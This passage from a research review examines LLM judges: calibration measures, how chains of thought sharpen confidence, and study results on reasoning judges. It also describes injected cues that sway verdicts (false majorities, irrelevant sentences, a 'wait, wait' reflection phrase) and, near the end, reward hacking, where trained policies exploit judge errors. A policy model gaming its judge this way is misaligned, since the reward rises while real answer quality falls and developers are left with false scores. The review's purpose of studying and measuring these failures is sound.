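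Verdict-token probabilities require no extra runs, but many commercial services don't provide them. Agreement across runs can be measured for any judge, but it requires running the judge several times and gives only a coarse estimate of confidence. For example, a judge that picks A in 90% of its runs has about a 35% chance of picking A in all ten runs of a sample, which would make it appear certain.

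A scalar model is trained to produce Bradley-Terry probabilities, and its loss is lowest when they match how often annotators choose each answer. This favours calibration on pairs similar to the training data but doesn't guarantee it on unfamiliar pairs, such as the RewardBench problems on which Mahan and colleagues' scalar model scored below chance. The studies below test the other three sources.

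### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives five verdicts:

| Verdict | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | no | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

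ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) · |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The judge was right on 67% of the verdicts it gave with 90% confidence and 50% of those it gave with 60% confidence. Weighting the gaps between confidence and accuracy by the share of verdicts at each confidence level gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of (3/5) · 23.3 + (2/5) · 10 = 18 percentage points.

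The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

The judge's Brier score is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27. Lower is better, and a judge that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, so this judge's stated confidence is less accurate than an uninformative 50% on every verdict.

ECE can be zero even when confidence is useless for identifying errors. If the judge had stated 60% confidence in all five verdicts, its ECE would be zero because it was right on three of them, but its Brier score would only improve to 0.24. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right from wrong verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is constant and 0.58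 for the five verdicts in the table.

### How a chain of thought hides doubt

Sharpening is a direct result of how a reasoning judge produces its verdict. The verdict token depends on the chain of thought c, so the judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over every chain it might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(c) · P(A given c)

Suppose a judge's reasoning chain supports A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and after each chain the judge gives 99% probability to the answer that chain supports. Then P(A) = 0.6 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.01, or about 60%. But a developer who runs the judge once and reads the verdict token's probability sees 99%. That number measures how clearly the chain points to a verdict. A single run doesn't show the uncertainty about which chain the judge will write.

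Wang, Zhang and Choi measured sharpening by the spread (standard deviation) of a judge's probabilities over its options. With two options coded 0 and 1, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), so we can convert it to the probability p of the preferred answer that would produce it if p were the same on every pair:

| Judge and benchmark | Spread without reasoning | Equivalent p | Spread with reasoning | Equivalent p |
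|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 99.9996% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 | 98.7% | 0.012 | 99.99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 | 88.6% | 0.215 | 95.1% |

GPT-4o was already close to certain without reasoning, so sharpening made an existing problem worse.

The lost information also affects accuracy. Taking the probability-weighted average of a judge's output was more accurate than taking its single most probable score or verdict in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 cases for judges that score answers. For judges that name the better of two answers, reasoning usually helped, except with GPT-4o on RewardBench. The small judge Prometheus-2-7B was right on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

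Reasoning can therefore improve the Brier score despite sharpening, if it corrects enough verdicts. Llama's Brier score for picking the better answer improved from 0.214 to 0.187 on RewardBench. GPT-4o had fewer errors for reasoning to correct, and its Brier scores were always best without reasoning. Reasoning also made severe position bias more common, as expected from sharpening. These results come from four models not trained to reason, with one reasoning prompt for each type of judging.

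### Reasoning judges on difficult pairs

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models, including several trained to reason, on 350 JudgeBench pairs. Their prompts asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, so an ordinary chat model had to give its verdict before explaining it, while a reasoning model could reason before replying. The table gives ECE in percentage points for nine of the judges, along with their accuracy in the stated-confidence test. The first five were trained to reason, although Qwen3 can also answer without reasoning.

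| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement over ten runs | ECE, verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 65.7% | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Llama distilled from R1 | 59.7% | 31.0 | 15.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
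| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 36.2 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

The three strongest reasoning judges had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence, but they were also the most accurate, which limits how overconfident they could be. A judge that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, which would be 23 points for R1 and 50 for V3. R1's actual ECE was 52% of that maximum and V3's was 72%, so R1 was still better calibrated after adjusting for accuracy, but by a smaller margin. On this adjusted measure, the two distilled models (77–80%) did no better than GPT-4.1 (72%).

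High confidence was still informative for the best judges. R1 and Qwen3 each gave more than 60% of their verdicts with confidence near the ends of the scale, and 88–91% of those verdicts were right. Llama-3.3-70B gave 43% of its verdicts with confidence in the same range, and only 54% of those were right.

Agreement across runs was better calibrated than stated confidence for R1 and both distilled models, but worse for all four chat models in the table. This is probably because a judge varies less between runs when it goes straight to its verdict, as Yorke found with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's ten runs must nearly always have agreed here too, because its ECE of 34.9 points was close to its error rate of 36.9%.

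The verdict-token results don't fit a simple account of sharpening, which predicts that R1's confidence would be close to 100% after reasoning. R1's average confidence was at most about 85%, because its accuracy in this test was 78.3% and average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. V3's confidence was close to 100% without a chain of thought. Sharpening describes the effect of a chain of thought within one model, and differences in training can outweigh that effect when we compare models.

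The low accuracies are another reason for caution. Random guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy, but Mistral-Nemo scored 20.3%. Counting a verdict as right only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders would produce such low figures, but Tian and colleagues don't mention that rule. If they used it, they compared confidence in one verdict with accuracy across two verdicts, which would exaggerate overconfidence, especially for judges with strong position bias.

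### Why reasoning can break calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why agreement across sampled answers is sometimes calibrated without any training for it. Their theory concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chatbots:

1. Suppose a model's most common answer appears in 70% of samples on certain questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Making those answers slightly less probable would improve its predictions of the training text.
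2. Training should already have found any such improvement that the model can easily learn. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would help.
3. To make the adjustment, the model has to know from the start of its reply how likely it is to end up at each answer.

A model can usually meet the third condition when asked for the capital of France, but not when it is about to work through a long calculation, because it can't yet predict the result. Reasoning is useful because it lets a model reach answers it could not have given immediately, and this also removes the basis for calibration.

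The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on general knowledge and mathematics, sampling 50 replies per question. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even small ones. With a chain of thought, they became underconfident in mathematics. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many chains reached a different one. If the right answer appears in 60% of chains on every question, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

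Chat models using a chain of thought were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. The researchers attribute such models' overconfidence to training that maximises rewards. In one model family, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on preference pairs.

To test the third condition directly, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

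The experiments involve answering questions, whereas a judge chooses from only two or three verdicts. Most judges are also chat models, which the theory doesn't cover. Still, the theory suggests that agreement among sampled verdicts is least trustworthy on pairs where the judge must work out a solution, and these are the pairs where reasoning improves accuracy most.

### Stated probabilities of newer models

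Newer models' stated confidence can be useful. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to answer 200 private four-option questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions involve physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts nobody could know without having been there. Guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

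| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. GPT-5 improved from low to standard effort and then levelled off. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves calibration, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so part of the gain may come from more correct answers.

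The test doesn't include preference verdicts, and a model can be calibrated on arithmetic without being calibrated on pairs of responses that are close in quality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, so developers who want to use a new model as a judge will usually have to check its calibration themselves.

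### Reading confidence from inside the judge

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a judge's uncertainty from its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They took the last token's hidden state from a middle layer and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the verdict was right. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, like the final layer that a scalar reward model uses to compute its reward from hidden states. They fitted it on 4,000 labelled examples to minimise the Brier score, without changing the judge.

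They compared the probe with stated confidence and with agreement over ten runs. J1-Llama-70B is one of the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen-32B is a general model prompted to reason. The figures are ECE in percentage points:

| Judge and pairs | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B, pairs with a correct answer | 7.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
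| J1-Llama-70B, human preferences | 12.0 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| J1-Llama-70B, JudgeBench | 15.5 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B, RewardBench | 7.8 | 3.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-32B, pairs with a correct answer | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-32B, human preferences | 19.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The first two sets for each judge come from the same collection as the probe's training examples, but JudgeBench and RewardBench do not. The probe did well on JudgeBench but was the worst method on RewardBench, where both judges are right on about 94% of pairs. On such easy pairs, a judge that always reports near-certainty is nearly calibrated, while the probe's confidence was too low.

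Qwen's ten-run results look suspect as a point of comparison. On the mathematics pairs, its ECE for agreement was 29 points, although a single run with stated confidence was right on 95.6% of them. If the sampled runs were equally accurate, they would agree with one another at least 95.6% of the time, and the ECE could not be that large. The sampled runs must have been much less accurate or have failed in some other way, perhaps by producing ties or unreadable scores.

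Reinforcement learning can also make agreement across runs a less reliable sign that a verdict is right. On human preference pairs, the 8B Llama judge's accuracy rose from 57.7% before J1 training to 60.5% after it. With agreement across ten runs as the measure of confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 14.3 to 31.0 points. This suggests that training made the judge's verdicts agree much more often across runs without making them much more accurate. The 70B version's calibration error fell slightly.

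The probe mostly corrects the confidence scale and adds little ability to spot errors. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.632 for J1-Llama-70B, compared with 0.620 for stated confidence, and 0.712 for Qwen-32B, compared with 0.692. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence did better. The probability of the judge's own text distinguished correct from incorrect verdicts poorly for most judges. For Qwen-32B, its AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

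*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe was better calibrated than stated confidence and token probabilities for two reasoning models. The probe's confidence closely matched accuracy, while the other two measures were miscalibrated mainly at high confidence. The probe was also better at distinguishing correct reasoning chains from incorrect ones.

A probe needs about a tenth of the computation of ten runs, but it requires access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. It also requires a set of verdicts already known to be right or wrong. Radharapu and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain the probe whenever the judge changes.

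Several judges can be combined without access to their hidden states. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts, stated confidence and explanations of several other models and asked it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B in that role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a majority vote. But R1 did worse in this role than on its own, with its ECE rising from 12.1 to 21.4 points.

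### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A cheaper repair is to leave the judge alone and convert its stated confidence s into a better number. Temperature scaling does this with one adjustable value T, and Platt scaling with two, a and b:

temperature: sigmoid(logit(s) / T)
Platt: sigmoid(a · logit(s) + b), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The developer chooses the values that work best on verdicts already known to be right or wrong.

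Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Their 13 judges gave the probability that a single answer was correct, on eight tasks from arithmetic and programming to summarisation. In the main experiment, with eight small judges and 448 transfers from one task to another, the average Brier score before correction was 0.414:

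| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled answers from the new task helped more than a correction carried over from elsewhere. But even the best average Brier score was 0.243, barely below the 0.25 that a constant 50% confidence would give. Most of the gain came from making badly overconfident judges less certain.

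Correcting a judge's confidence with Platt scaling fitted on another task was riskier for better judges. It worsened 55% of transfers among four newer models of 7–9 billion parameters, and it raised the average Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's one large commercial model, by 0.052. Fitting it on 16 answers from the new task lowered that score by the same amount.

The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two tasks was a weak predictor of how well the correction worked, with a correlation of 0.25 that fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled examples from the new task can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions, because the same confidence scores are compatible with very different error rates.

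The study limited judges to eight tokens, so none wrote out their reasoning, and it included no pairwise verdicts. Reasoning judges may be harder to correct with temperature scaling, which keeps the order of the confidence scores. A developer who reviews the least confident tenth of verdicts will review the same ones after correction. If a judge states 95% on nearly every pair, the correction can lower that number to match its average accuracy, but it can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

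## Which errors persist when a judge reasons?

Reasoning judges still make errors that have little to do with the quality of the answers, especially when the question doesn't settle which answer is better. A false claim about what most people prefer, an irrelevant sentence or a phrase that sounds thoughtful can change their verdicts. Even when they reach the right verdict, their stated reasons often leave out what people noticed. Stronger models make far fewer errors on pairs with a correct answer, but they agree with human preferences only slightly more often than GPT-4o did in 2024.

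### False majorities and false authorities

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to questions whose better answer was known. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model distilled from R1 with the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o was the fifth judge. The questions came from four datasets of preference pairs and four sets of ten-option factual questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

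One cue falsely claimed that most people chose a wrong answer. Another cited an authority in support of it. Averaged over the four datasets of each kind, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Judge | False majority, preference | False majority, factual | False authority, preference | False authority, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
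| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| Llama distilled from R1 (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not protect a judge from a false majority. Their figures are slightly more favourable to reasoning, since each reasoning model lost less accuracy on preference pairs than its non-reasoning counterpart. But R1's average accuracy still fell from 70% to 50%, no better than guessing, and GPT-4o lost only 7 points without reasoning. R1's chains of thought began with an independent comparison of the answers, moved to the conflict with the majority, and ended with new criteria that favoured the majority's choice.

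Reasoning helped R1 resist a false authority in mathematics but made little difference in history. In mathematics, the false authority cut V3's accuracy from 60% to 33% but R1's only from 94% to 91%. In history, V3 lost 18 points and R1 lost 17. A judge can check a calculation by reasoning, but reasoning can't supply a historical fact that the model hasn't learned. The distilled model lost 32 points in history, while ordinary Llama lost 17.

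Small differences in the table mean little, because V3's accuracy without any cue on pairs from one preference dataset was 70% in the majority experiment and 54% in the authority experiment. The published majority results for history and psychology are also identical for both reasoning models, which suggests a copying error.

### Irrelevant and reflective-sounding text

The researchers also inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend." On one preference dataset, Emerton-DPO, attaching such a sentence to the better answer lowered V3's accuracy by 30 points, GPT-4o's by 24 and Llama's by 20. R1 lost 12 points and the distilled model 4, so reasoning did help here. On the factual questions, R1 never lost more than 4 points.

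Both DeepSeek models also had a position bias towards the second answer. On Emerton-DPO, R1 was right on 60% of pairs when the better answer came first and 85% when it came second. For V3 the figures were 39% and 93%. Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn from examples in which long deliberation leads to a final answer, and so treat whatever comes last as a conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and verdicts moved towards the second one.

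They call this "superficial reflection bias" and link it to training on reasoning. However, V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data, and they report this test only for that family. The bias may therefore come from a model's training data rather than from its reasoning before a verdict.

### How far better prompts helped

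Wang and colleagues tried three repairs on one preference dataset, Truthy-DPO, and on the chemistry questions. One prompt named the biases and told the judge to resist them. Another told it to reflect on whether it was biased, without naming any bias. The third gave five worked examples of unbiased judging. The table shows average accuracy over the five judges:

| Prompt | False majority, preference | False majority, chemistry | False authority, preference | False authority, chemistry |
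|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading cue | 64% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Cue, no repair | 47% | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| Cue, named biases | 66% | 48% | 66% | 53% |
| Cue, general reflection | 57% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Cue, worked examples | 74% | 54% | 78% | 51% |

With worked examples, the judges did better on preference pairs with a misleading cue than on pairs without one. Removing a bias should only restore the original accuracy, so something else must have contributed. In this test the cue, a majority or an authority, always supports a wrong answer, and the published examples do the same. A judge that learned to reject whatever the cue supports would get every pair right without comparing the answers. In chemistry, where there are ten options, rejecting the cued answer rules out only one, which may be why the examples helped less there. A fairer test would include cues that support the right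 answer.

General reflection helped R1 most in chemistry, raising its accuracy from 81% to 92% with a false majority and from 78% to 87% with a false authority. No repair changed average accuracy by more than 5 points in the position test.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The tests so far look only at the verdict. A different group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured whether a judge's reasons match those of people who compared the same answers. They call the measure rationale consistency and compute it as follows:

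1. Human annotators have already explained their preference between two answers. GPT-5 splits the explanation into three to seven specific points and drops vague remarks.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another model compares the two lists and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it identifies the same fault with the same key details, and 0 if it is missing, contradictory or too general. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason.
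4. The scores from the best overall matching are added up and divided by the number of human reasons.

rationale consistency = average over pairs of (total match score / number of human reasons)

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit. Answer B names the product and stays within the limit but omits the requested idea of playing in advance. The annotators noted all of this and preferred B.

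OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. The larger model, o3, noted the missing name, the excess length and B's omission, and scored 3 out of 4. The smaller o3-mini scored 0. It praised B for its emoji, clear labels and heading, "Under 100 Characters", and treated the heading as evidence about length without checking the length itself.

Across 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two were similarly accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower rationale consistency. The 19 models' accuracies fell between roughly 76% and 82%, while even the best rationale consistency was only about 40%. Eight of the models had these scores on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs:

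| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7% | 19.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.5% | 17.7% |

R1 scored higher than V3 on both sets, but o3-mini, which was also trained to reason, came last on both. Reasoning before a verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will find the faults people find.

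The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching. But a low score doesn't always mean the judge failed, because two people can reach the same verdict for different good reasons. The instructions for splitting the HelpSteer3 explanations also kept only faults, so a judge that correctly praised a strength might get no credit.

Mikhailov and colleagues used a different method, which tests whether one text implies another, and found similarly low overlap. Claude Sonnet 4's written reasons covered 39% of the human reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Pro's 36% and GPT-5's 31%. Coverage was lower when the verdict was wrong.

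### What training on reasons changed

A judge that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason can fail on new answers, because the feature it relied on may no longer go with quality. In the advertising example, B's heading happened to be true. The next answer might have the same heading above 150 characters of text, and a judge that relies on headings would still prefer it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether training could prevent this. They trained Qwen3 judges with 14 and 30 billion parameters on the HelpSteer3 pairs. One version of each got a reward for the right verdict alone. The other got

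reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × average precision of its reasons

Average precision is higher when a judge finds more of the annotators' reasons and lists them earlier. Suppose annotators gave four reasons, and the first and third items on the judge's list match two of them. The share of items so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the third and fourth items matched instead, it would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.21.

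| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style alone | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
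| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B judge | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B judge | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. During training, judges trained this way earned almost the same reward for their verdicts as judges trained on reasons, so vague reasons did not hurt the verdicts on those pairs. On JudgeBench, however, the judges trained on reasons scored higher, by 6.3 points for the 30B model and 9.1 points for the 14B model. This is good evidence that shortcuts learned from one set of pairs work poorly on others.

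This is weaker evidence that the written reasons determine the verdict. The researchers also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with 80% of the weight on reasons. That judge scored slightly higher on both benchmarks (87.8% on RM-Bench and 83.1% on JudgeBench), but its reasons contradicted its own verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the multiplied reward. Learning to notice real faults may improve verdicts even when the listed reasons don't lead to those verdicts.

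The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training, which these experiments don't test for.

### Several criteria at once

Of two answers, one can be more creative and the other more accurate. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can keep such criteria apart, using 25 multimodal models, which read images as well as text. The benchmark has 425 prompts, each with two answers and human verdicts on several criteria. The judge considers one criterion at a time.

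The open-ended part covers tasks such as describing a picture. The verifiable part covers mathematics, science and puzzles, but the two answers are either both correct or both incorrect, so the judge has to compare the quality of the reasoning. The table compares three OpenAI reasoning models with GPT-4o:

| Judge | Accuracy per criterion, open-ended | Accuracy per criterion, verifiable | All criteria right, open-ended | All criteria right, verifiable |
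|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 80.9% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| o3 | 69.2% | 77.9% | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 77.4% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 69.8% | 31.4% | 41.3% |

The reasoning models led GPT-4o by 8 to 11 points per criterion on verifiable tasks but had no lead on open-ended ones. The contrast was sharper on single criteria. When judging which solution to a verifiable task contained fewer false claims, o3 was right 84.2% of the time and GPT-4o 55.2%. GPT-4o did better at judging which open-ended answer was more creative and expressive, where it was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for o3 and 58.6% for GPT-5. These models also differ in other ways, so the gaps can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

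The low scores for getting every criterion right are consistent with moderate accuracy on each one. Open-ended prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, so a judge that is 70% accurate on each, with independent errors, would get them all right about 30% of the time.

Some kinds of training make judges worse at assessing criteria separately. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained to reason about problems such as mathematics and charts. These versions solved such problems better than the base model but were less likely to detect when criteria favoured different answers. The decline was large in UnifiedReward-7B, a judge built on the same base model. On verifiable prompts with a conflict, it picked different winners on the conflicting criteria only 22% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model, probably because its training data named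 only one overall winner per pair.

*MCJudgeBench* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in text judges that check an answer against several requirements. Reasoning raised their average scores, with each possible label weighted equally. Its effect on consistency depended on the model and the test, and it sometimes increased variation between runs.

### Errors that shrink in stronger models

The clearest improvement is on pairs with a correct answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges in March and April 2026 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and on MT-Bench, where human experts stated a preference. These are eight of the judges:

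| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |

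The error rate on JudgeBench fell from 33% with GPT-4o to under 4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but agreement with the MT-Bench experts rose by less than 2 points. Agreement may have little room left to rise, since the judges already agree with the experts more often than the experts agreed with one another.

The JudgeBench gains may not all come from reasoning. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, which Anthropic's extended thinking mode doesn't accept, so the Claude models probably judged without extended thinking. Their accuracy figures also exclude ties, so they aren't comparable with results from other studies. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, cite a JudgeBench score of only 59.8% for GPT-4o.

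Two other errors have probably shrunk. Rationale consistency rose from 25% for GPT-4o to 36% for GPT-5, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the HelpSteer3 pairs. False claims of majority support may also have less influence. They rarely swayed the Qwen judge that Lukassen and colleagues tested in October 2026, but that test used a different design from the 2025 study.

Studies disagree about whether an answer's length biases judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. But Lukassen and colleagues found that padding still biased the 2026 judges they tested. A correlation across ordinary pairs can miss a bias that appears when only the length changes.

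Judgments of open-ended quality have shown no such improvement, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on *Multi-Crit*. Position bias also persists in some recent models, including GPT-5.4. These studies did not test whether reflective-sounding text still sways newer models.

Stronger judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier judges from different companies were more accurate on RewardBench than open-weight ones, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. Six frontier judges supplied about as much independent evidence as 1.9 judges with unrelated errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy lead over the open-weight ones.

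## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge?

The policy learns to score highly with the judge, but its answers may not improve. In a March 2026 study, a stronger reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges and fell for those trained against non-reasoning judges. Part of the gain was spurious. An October 2026 study with a different reference mostly found the opposite ranking.

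### Why a fixed test can mislead

A judge is tested on a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy keeps writing new answers and shifts towards those the judge scores highly, so a rare error by the judge can become common. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that the judge mistakes for a merit, and the judge makes no other errors. It is then right about 99% of answers. But if each training step multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by 1.05, the flawed share reaches 57% after 100 steps and 99% after 200. By then the judge is wrong about nearly every answer the policy writes, although its test score has not changed.

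Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when true quality falls as the reward rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes overoptimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful when people optimise for it.

The effect is easy to see in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school problems, using rewards from judges that marked solutions correct or incorrect without reasoning first. With a 1.5B-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate for a 0.5B policy's answers rose from 68% to 100% in 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The 7B judge also accepted a larger policy's solution that was correct until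 the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. A judge that did the addition would catch that error, but Wang didn't test reasoning judges.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test still partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten scalar reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, and treated each in turn as the true standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports reward models that did well on the benchmark and at picking the best answer but lagged in reinforcement learning.

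*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark answers usually come from models other than the policy, so one possible remedy is to test the judge on the policy's own answers. When Wen and colleagues tried this, predictions did not consistently improve. Answers collected before training can't include the ones the policy learns to write later. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead tracks the judge's accuracy throughout training and counts a decline as reward hacking, but this requires knowing which verdicts are right.

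### One reference for judges and policies

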